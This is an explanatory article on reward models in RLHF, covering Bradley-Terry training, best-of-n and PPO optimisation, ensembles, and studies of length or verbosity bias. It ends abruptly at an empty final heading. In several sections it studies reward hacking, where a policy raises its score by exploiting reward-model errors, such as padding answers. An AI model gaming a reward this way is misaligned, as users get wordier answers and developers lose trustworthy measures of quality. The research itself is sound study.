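# Length bias in reward models and the limits of reward model ensembles

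## How reward models are trained, optimised and combined

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use these numbers to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and to choose among several of the assistant's draft answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also fine-tune on example answers and run reinforcement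 learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. RLHF remains the main tool for style and other qualities that a program can't check.

Length bias is one of the best-known errors in reward model scores. Many reward models have scored longer answers higher than their quality warrants, and developers who optimise a language model against such scores get longer answers. One proposed defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging the scores cancels errors that differ between the models but keeps errors they all make, so the protection depends on how much of the length error the models share.

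### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label on the answer that somebody preferred. A labeller gives no score, only a choice, so developers need a rule that connects choices with scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

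P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 of 100 labellers would choose A. Equal scores give 50 of 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

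To build a reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the parameters until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as a loss to minimise, where y⁺ is the preferred answer of a pair and y⁻ the other one:

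loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all pairs

In the example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it reflects quality. Length is such a feature if labellers choose longer answers somewhat more often than shorter ones.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

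The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n, which draws n answers y₁, …, yₙ from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

best answer = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and requires generating n answers for each one the user sees. Researchers measure how far it shifts the output from the original policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, where the bound is still only about 10.

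Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually through many small updates with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective has two parts:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which it started. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from that copy, and β sets its size. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which PPO can only approximate:

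π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt x add up to one. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, which may be due to high quality or a large error. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores 1% of the policy's answers above all the rest. Best-of-64 then returns one of these answers 47% of the time, because one among the 64 candidates is enough. Gao and colleagues work out a milder case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The gain in score then splits between them in proportion to their variances. If the variances are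 equal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better in quality, and the other point is error.

In that mild case more optimisation never hurts, since expected quality still rises with the score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, true reward (simulated with a larger reward model) first rose and then fell. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot produce that fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n as vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers from the policy, and the highest-scoring answer among thousands of candidates is seldom typical.

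The solution above shows the same tendency in reinforcement learning. If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives the overrated answer 1.6 times the probability of the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is e⁵, about 148. A stronger penalty reduces this distortion, but it also reduces the gains from real quality, because it depends on distance from the starting model and not on which scores are wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Helping or Herding?* and add that a policy should move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is real. In their experiments, reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and so further from the answers the reward model was trained on.

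### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the answer. Overoptimisation is a related term for the stage at which further optimisation lowers true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. Practically every learned reward model is therefore hackable in principle, so the useful question is whether a given amount of optimisation is enough to make true quality fall.

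*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. This threshold is demanding for length, so a policy whose answers doubled in length and became slightly more helpful would not count as hacking, even if most of its gain in score came from the extra words. The looser everyday sense counts that part of the gain as hacking, and it is the relevant sense for most of the evidence about length.

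### Length correlation and length bias

A reward model that scores longer answers higher may be scoring them correctly. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer is "Wash it with soap." The other tells the user to blot the stain, rinse it from the back with cold water, work in some washing-up liquid, and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain has gone, because heat sets it. The second answer is better as well as longer, so it should get the higher score.

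Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is "Canberra." The other praises the question, says that Australia has several well-known cities, names Canberra as the capital, and then repeats it. The second answer has at least five times as many words but adds nothing the user wanted, so it is an error for a reward model to score it higher.

Both pairs contribute to the length correlation, the statistical link between length and score. Only the Canberra pair shows length bias, a difference in score that length causes when quality is held fixed. Length bias is usually called verbosity bias when it favours longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measure the correlation among eight answers to the same prompt. They acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. Comparing answers within one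 prompt removes the effect of prompts that call for more text, but it cannot distinguish a longer answer that scores higher because it is better, as in the wine stain pair, from one that scores higher because of its length, as in the Canberra pair.

Measuring how an attribute itself affects a reward model's score requires an intervention. The naive estimate is the average score of answers with the attribute minus the average score of answers without it, which includes the effects of anything else correlated with the attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to estimate the average of R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)), where R is the reward model's score and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute. Such pairs are not available in practice. A language model can rewrite an answer to be longer, but it tends to fix typos and grammar too, which also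 affects the score. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each answer to change the attribute, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, so that the effects of the incidental fixes cancel. This works if those fixes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the answer's other properties.

Researchers differ on what a reward model free of length bias should do. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) requires full invariance, meaning that the score must stay the same if length changes while everything that length does not influence is held fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) require only that wordiness by itself should not make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. They use school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. Their requirement seems more sensible,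 since readers can reasonably dislike padding and a reward model is not wrong to penalise it slightly. It also catches models that reward or penalise length too much, and Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalise wordy correct answers too heavily.

### Combining several reward models

The members of an ensemble must differ from each other. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed, which sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of this type, which they call finetune ensembles. They also built pretrain ensembles, in which each member starts from a separately pretrained language model.

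Ensembles commonly use one of four rules to combine their members' scores into a single score. The table applies each rule to two invented answers. All five members give answer A a score near 1. Answer B is padded. Four members score it at about 0.5, and the fifth scores it far too high.

| Rule | A (1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8) | B (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.50 |
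| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −0.20 |

The mean reduces the fifth member's error to a fifth of its size, which is not enough here, and B wins. Coste and colleagues warn of exactly this: the mean is not a conservative rule, because a policy can still profit from one faulty member. The median ignores the outlier. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, at the price that a single member which underrates a good answer can sink it. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement, the spread of the members' scores for one answer. (Coste and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the variance times an adjustable coefficient.)

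The hope behind all four rules is that the members make different errors, so that when one overrates an answer, the others do not. Eisenstein and colleagues state this as an assumption, but in their experiments they found errors that every member shared.

### The constant that spoils the median and the minimum

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, which has to be dealt with before reward models can be combined. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x does not change the difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), the predicted probabilities or the loss. For a single reward model this is harmless. Best-of-n picks the same answer, since the candidates' scores all shift by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under the KL penalty does not change either, because every answer's weight is multiplied by the same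 factor exp(C(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x).

In an ensemble, however, each member can settle on a constant of its own. Take three members and two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Member 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Member 3 with C(x) = −5 | −4.8 | −4.4 |

With the first three rows, all four rules choose A. Replacing member 3's scores with the last row, which expresses the same preferences, changes the minimum to −4.8 for A and −4.4 for B. The minimum rule now chooses B, only because member 3 gives every answer its lowest score and so determines the result. The mean minus the standard deviation also switches to B, because the arbitrary shift increases the spread. Raising member 1's scores by 5 and lowering member 2's by 5 instead switches the median to B, because member 3's score is then the middle one for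 both answers. Only the mean's choice is unaffected, because the shifts change the mean by the same amount for A and B.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the freedom during training. They add a regularising term, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The weight η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would drive the sums away from zero, so the sign has to be a minus.) The term penalises a pair with scores of 6 and 5 more than a pair with 0.5 and −0.5, although both express the same preference, so training pushes every member to centre its scores at the same place. Gao and colleagues also recentred their reward models, by setting the average score of the initial policy to zero, but a single shift for the whole model does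 not remove differences between prompts. Reward models that learn from labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, do not need this correction, because those labels already fix the level of the score.

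## Measured preference for length in human labels and reward models

Hu, Song and colleagues found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) that the chosen answers in 14 widely used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to human labelling, but in one of the datasets a reward model chose the preferred answers, and in another GPT-4 wrote new answers to replace them.

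The length gap between chosen and rejected answers is small in some human-labelled data. HH-RLHF is a public collection from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), its chosen answers average 956 characters and its rejected ones 940. The difference is about three words. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the answers they compare, lists lengths of 142 words for chosen answers and 130 for rejected ones.

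The average length gap can be small even when the longer answer usually wins, and training depends mostly on how often it wins. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the chosen answer is 30 words longer, and that in the other 40 it is 38 words shorter. The average gap is only 2.8 words, but a reward model that always picks the longer answer is right 60% of the time. The averages for HH-RLHF do not show whether its pairs follow this pattern.

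People may choose the longer answer because it is better, since it more often contains the step, exception or example that makes an explanation usable. They may also be using length as a shortcut. A labeller who has two minutes and knows no tax law cannot check two explanations of a tax rule, and may assume that the longer one is better informed. Both reasons can affect the same dataset, and even the same labeller, but they produce the same label. To learn the difference, a reward model also needs pairs in which the longer answer loses because its extra words add nothing.

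### Correlations between length and score

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of the same pattern in reward models. Shen and colleagues used a reward model trained on the HH data to score 4,000 answers from a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, then plotted score against length. Longer answers tended to get higher scores. The correlation coefficients in their appendix are modest, although they call the correlation strong. The coefficients are 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for setups based on the language models BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca. Squaring each coefficient gives the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relation with length accounts for, which is about 15%, 8% and 3%.

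Shen and colleagues argue that the correlation contradicts human intent, because length alone should not decide how helpful or harmless an answer is. But the plot includes no independent measure of quality, so the longer answers may have been better. (Their own causal diagram allows for this. It treats length as a confounder, linked both to the features people care about and to annotators' liking for long answers.)

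A correlation that pools answers to many prompts, as theirs seems to, has a further problem. Bradley-Terry training does not fix the level of scores for each prompt, so a reward model may give higher scores to every answer on prompts that need long answers. Length and score will then correlate even if length does not affect the relative scores of answers to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward for five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 across all prompts together, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n, which always compares answers to the same prompt. Studies that report only the correlation across all prompts therefore probably overstate how much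 length affects which answer best-of-n chooses.

### Detailed, original and concise answers

To vary answer length directly, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer instructions normally, concisely with only the most important points, and in detail with all relevant aspects. All ten reward models they tested gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. The overall averages were 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for normal and 1.16 for concise answers, but the models use different scales, so the order is more informative than the averages. In nine of the ten, the drop from normal to concise was larger than the gain from normal to detailed, which suggests that extra detail brings diminishing returns.

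Hu and colleagues present this as length bias in the reward models, but their own human evaluation makes that doubtful. They asked 25 people who work with language models to compare GPT-4's detailed and concise answers with its ordinary ones. The detailed answers won 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%, so the reward models ranked the three versions in the same order as people did. Asking for a comprehensive answer changes the content as well as the length, so this experiment resembles the wine stain pair more than the Canberra pair.

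People also responded to the length of the competing answer. When the concise answers were compared with answers in the same length band instead of ordinary GPT-4 answers, their human win rate rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, which removed about half of their shortfall from 50%. Raters may have preferred the longer answers for their extra content or for their length itself, and this kind of comparison can't separate the two explanations.

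Hu and colleagues explain such results by splitting the quality that an evaluator sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction, which Hu and colleagues estimate with conditional entropy. Longer answers generally have more information mass. On this account, length helps an answer only by adding information.

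Hu and colleagues tested the split by varying one part at a time, with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers, as did long answers full of unrelated detail. Answers written to be logical won more than half, although their information mass was about the same. When the researchers instead varied the amount of information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

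They also had GPT-4 write answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five length bands. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and the win rates are against its ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Length requested | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 146 words | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 words | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 words | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 words | 71.2% |
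| 800–1,000 words | 913 words | 67.0% |

The estimated information mass rises from each band to the next, but the win rate falls in the last one. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, because very long answers become less consistent. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which desirability does not depend on length. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since lower desirability can account for any long answer that loses. Separating desirability from information mass is still useful as a description, because it explains how one evaluator can favour long answers in general and reject an answer that only repeats itself.

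### Padding a correct answer

Problems with a known correct answer avoid much of this difficulty, because a longer answer can't be more correct than a short one that is already right. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models this way, presenting correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and badly on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer does. In 2024 even the best reward models struggled to beat random guessing on the hard pairs. But these pairs combine length with formatting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

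Fein and colleagues varied the wordiness of the correct answer and left the incorrect answer unchanged. They used school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. A small language model from Meta attempted each problem 100 times, and they sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct attempt to be at least two to three times longer, adding explanation and context but keeping the same result. These padded versions averaged 477 words.

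Each reward model scored all three answers. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one, first when the correct answer was concise and then when it was padded. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
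| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant released in 2023, does no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect arithmetic when the two answers have similar lengths. When the correct answer is padded with extra words, the model picks it 83.7% of the time. That accuracy comes from verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, rather than from understanding the problem.

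The four newer models make the opposite error. They recognise correct arithmetic fairly well but do worse when the correct answer is padded. Padding removes most of AllenAI-Llama-8B's advantage over guessing. The drop in accuracy is smallest, at 7.5 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their tests.

Fein and colleagues trace the reversal to training data. The developers of the newer models curated their data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and they may have overcorrected. This can easily happen under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores then give it an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If curators remove some pairs that the longer answer won and add some that a padded answer lost, until the longer answer wins only 45% of the time,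 the advantage becomes log(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, and the reward model penalises length. The advantage is zero only at exactly 50%, and data balanced for chat may not be balanced for mathematics.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. DeBERTa differs from the newer models in architecture, size and ability as well as data, and Fein and colleagues did not train the same model with and without curation. The three Skywork models offer some support, because they share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and all three penalise padding. An ensemble that averaged these three models would therefore keep the penalty.

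The subject may matter too. A longer solution to an arithmetic problem has more steps that can go wrong, and in this experiment the incorrect attempts were slightly longer than the correct ones. A reward model could have learned from such data that long solutions are more likely to be wrong. The quality of the padding may also matter, because a small language model wrote it. If the rewriting sometimes introduced mistakes, a strict reward model should lower the score.

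The reversal looks less general in the correlations that Fein and colleagues report for the same models. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction, the three Skywork models have weak positive length correlations, between 0.07 and 0.13, and only AllenAI-Llama-8B has a negative one, −0.06. Among ordinary answers to the same arithmetic problem, all four correlations are within 0.03 of zero. So a reward model can mark down a solution padded to nearly three times its length and still score longer chat answers slightly higher. Many older reward models favour length, but for the leading models in this test, the direction of the preference depends on the task and on what the extra words contain.

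### Measurements that still find verbosity bias

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that models that were recent at the time preferred a wordy answer to a plain one 60.1% of the time. They tested four reward models trained on an earlier collection of Skywork data and three commercial language models acting as judges. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, they made a plain and a wordy version of an answer, using the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues.

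Three people judged each of the same pairs, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across these four features and length, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and human choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). These averages cover all five features, so they can't serve as an estimate for length alone.

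The wordy versions add some information as well as padding. In one published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long, clumsy one that also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. This may partly explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues' result differs from that of Fein and colleagues. The two groups also tested different generations of reward models on different tasks. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a wordy answer with a plain version of itself, whereas Fein and colleagues compared each version with a wrong answer.

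A length preference also appears in texts of only a sentence or two. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) analysed how reward models choose between two scenarios, averaging about 15 words each, in a test of utilitarian judgement. Every model analysed favoured the longer scenario, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log-odds for each additional token (a word or part of a word). Five extra tokens would raise a scenario's chance of winning an otherwise tied comparison from 50% to between 59% and 67%. But adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03, because the two sides of the test have almost equal lengths on average. Length can therefore affect individual choices while having almost no effect on a benchmark's overall accuracy.

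*CoLD* (2025) also describes verbosity bias in mathematics, in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Redundant phrasing and wordy transitions are associated with higher scores in these models, although they do not improve the reasoning. The penalty that Fein and colleagues measured therefore does not apply to mathematics in general. Models that score steps may behave differently from models that score whole answers, and the training data also differ.

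### When length is a legitimate signal

Whether these preferences are errors depends on the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human judgement, so in their view a reward model should favour the wordy version about as often as people do on the same pairs, which need not be half the time. This allows for tasks where people want detail. But if the labellers took length as a sign of quality because they could not check the content, a reward model that matches them will copy the mistake.

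Fein and colleagues use correctness as their standard, which does not depend on anyone's taste for long answers. This standard is limited because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. For example, someone who asks for advice on a difficult conversation with a landlord may want two sentences or two pages.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports results by Bu and colleagues (2025) that are evidence against removing length altogether. Two methods that weakened the link between length and score also made the reward models less accurate overall at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled, so length evidently helped to predict the labels on those prompts. The longer answers weren't necessarily better, because the annotators' choices define what counts as a failure. If the annotators had chosen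 those answers only for their length, a reward model that ignored length would have failed in the same way.

Preferring longer answers is probably justified only when the extra length comes with content the user wanted. Hu and colleagues describe a case where it didn't. The task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 as judge preferred a discussion of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter answer. In preference data, length may accompany wanted content often enough to be a useful clue. It becomes less reliable once a policy is optimised against the score, because the policy can usually add words more easily than it can add something the user needs.

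## Experiments tracing longer answers to the reward model

To establish that a reward model makes a policy write more, researchers have to optimise the policy against the reward model, compare its answers before and after, and then alter the reward to see whether the length changes too. A correlation between length and score among existing answers is not enough. Singhal and colleagues ran a detailed series of such experiments in 2023. Their reward models and policies started from LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released that year, which is weak by current standards.

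The experiments used three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack takes technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites and counts the answer with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers of a pair under different instructions, one of which might, for example, include a request for unhelpful output. The preferred answer was determined by these instructions, without anyone judging the finished answers.

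| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | people | upvotes | instructions to the writing model |
| Number of pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlations between reward score and length are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt. The preference labels favor longer answers only slightly, yet the scores correlate strongly with length. The correlation is strongest for WebGPT, even though its labels favor longer answers the least. Its reward model is also less than 6 percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

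### How far the labels favour length

Suppose a reward model receives only one fact about each pair, namely which answer is longer. It can then learn only one number, the advantage d that it gives to the longer answer. If the longer answer wins a share p of the pairs, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

loss(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the actual share, σ(d) = p, which gives

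d = log(p / (1 − p))

This is 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three datasets. A reward model that also recognises quality may learn a different number. If longer answers win only because they are more complete, and the reward model can detect completeness, it should give length itself no advantage.

An advantage of 0.23 can still go with a correlation of 0.72, because a correlation does not measure how large an effect is. It measures how large the effect is compared with everything else that moves the score. If the part of the score that comes from length has a standard deviation of s_L, the rest has a standard deviation of s_R, and the two parts are unrelated, then

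correlation = s_L / √(s_L² + s_R²)

If four of eight answers count as long and get 0.23 extra points, s_L is 0.115, and a correlation of 0.72 requires an s_R of only 0.11. If the reward model had learned enough about accuracy and relevance to raise s_R to 0.5, the same length bonus would give a correlation of 0.22. The high correlation on WebGPT may therefore be due as much to the reward model learning too little about accuracy and relevance as to what it learned about length.

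### Why length is easy to learn

The way reward models are trained may explain this imbalance. At the start of training, the two answers in a pair have nearly equal scores, and every pair pushes up the score of its preferred answer with about the same force. In 1,000 WebGPT pairs, 557 pushes favour the longer answer and 443 the shorter one. This surplus of 114 disappears only once the reward model scores the longer answer 0.23 higher than the shorter one. If 20 of these pairs contained an answer with a wrong date, and that answer always lost, wrong dates would predict the label perfectly but supply only 20 pushes. The reward model would also have to have learned the right date to use them, whereas length differs in nearly every pair and can be detected without any knowledge of the subject.

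Singhal and colleagues looked for this pattern during training. They trained each reward model for five passes over the data and, from the second pass on, recorded its confidence in every pair, which they defined as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For most pairs the average confidence stayed near zero, so the reward models made little progress on them. They then sorted the pairs by confidence and checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one. It nearly always was in the pairs the model ranked correctly with high confidence. In the pairs it confidently got wrong, the model had usually scored a longer, rejected answer above a shorter, preferred one.

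This pattern would be expected if length were among the strongest features in the scores. It is weaker evidence about why the models learned to rely on length, since any model that scores by length, whatever the reason, will be confident about the pairs that longer answers won and wrong about the others. A further experiment suggests that the easy pairs are not the only source of the bias. Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on the half of the pairs with middling confidence, and the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It fell further on Stack, to 0.31, but accuracy there dropped by more than 10 points. Larger reward models, built on LLaMA-2 13B, were only slightly more accurate than the original ones.

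### Gains in score at equal length

PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Two side experiments suggest that the preferences, rather than PPO, caused the increase. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness on data from Anthropic. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model, did lengthen answers on all three helpfulness datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

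Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the gain in score came from length. Suppose that answers of 100 tokens score 0 and answers of 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 90%, the average score rises by 0.7, even though scores at each length are unchanged. To separate out this effect, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens, measured the gain within each band, and averaged these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each band. This average was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%.

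Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the maximum length in training, which left the policy little room to raise its score by writing more. In WebGPT, by contrast, the average length more than doubles, so fewer old and new answers share a length band, which weakens that figure. The method also divides up the score rather than the quality, so when a longer answer scores higher because it has more useful content, the method counts that as a gain from length.

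Comparing the score gains with judged win rates gives a rough idea of how far the scores exceeded quality. The average score rose by 0.82 on WebGPT, 0.89 on Stack and 0.94 on RLCD. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with that advantage should win about 70% of its comparisons with an answer from the starting policy. The average over many prompts would be somewhat lower because the gain varies between prompts. The study's simulated judges gave the trained policies win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

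### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model altogether and trained policies with a formula that knows nothing about content:

reward = 1 − |length / N − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly N tokens. N was 156 for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and the usual KL penalty still applied. A panel of 12 simulated annotators (OpenAI models with different prompts) judged the results on 500 held-out questions for each dataset. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting policy, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

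| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 questions, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first two rows do not differ reliably. In direct comparisons with the policy trained on the learned reward, the length-only policy won 48% on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack it won only 43%, a significant loss, although both policies had beaten the starting policy by about the same margin. This agrees with the other signs that the Stack reward model had learned something besides length. The Stack answers also grew unexpectedly, from an average of 203 tokens to 252, even though the target was 200.

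The simulated judges may also be biased toward longer answers. GPT-4 was one of the models on the panel, and Hu and colleagues later found that its preference for longer answers continued up to about 700 words. If the judges share the reward model's bias, they will rate a length-only policy highly whether or not its answers are better. Dubois and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in AlpacaEval, which uses an automatic judge. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts that adjusting AlpacaEval's results for length raised their agreement with the human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

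The last row of the table is some evidence that the judge does not simply prefer the longer answer. In that row, the starting policy writes eight answers and the longest is kept, with no training. These answers are longer than those of the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but they win less often (48% against 56% on WebGPT, and 52% against 64% on RLCD). The policies without a KL penalty provide similar evidence, since on RLCD they wrote 163 tokens and won only 51% of the time.

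The reply is partial because the longest of eight answers probably often rambles or repeats itself. Judges could dislike rambling and still give undeserved credit to long, coherent answers. The control reveals little on Stack, because both methods produced answers of nearly the same length and had nearly the same win rate. A stricter check would compare only answers of equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this for a different purpose, to test whether its own reward models led to better answers or just longer ones. It kept only pairs that differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 cases per setting, and its models still won 52% to 58%.

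The length-only experiment supports only the conclusion that, on WebGPT and RLCD, training with the learned reward models added little that these judges valued beyond what training with a length target achieved.

### Restraining the policy during training

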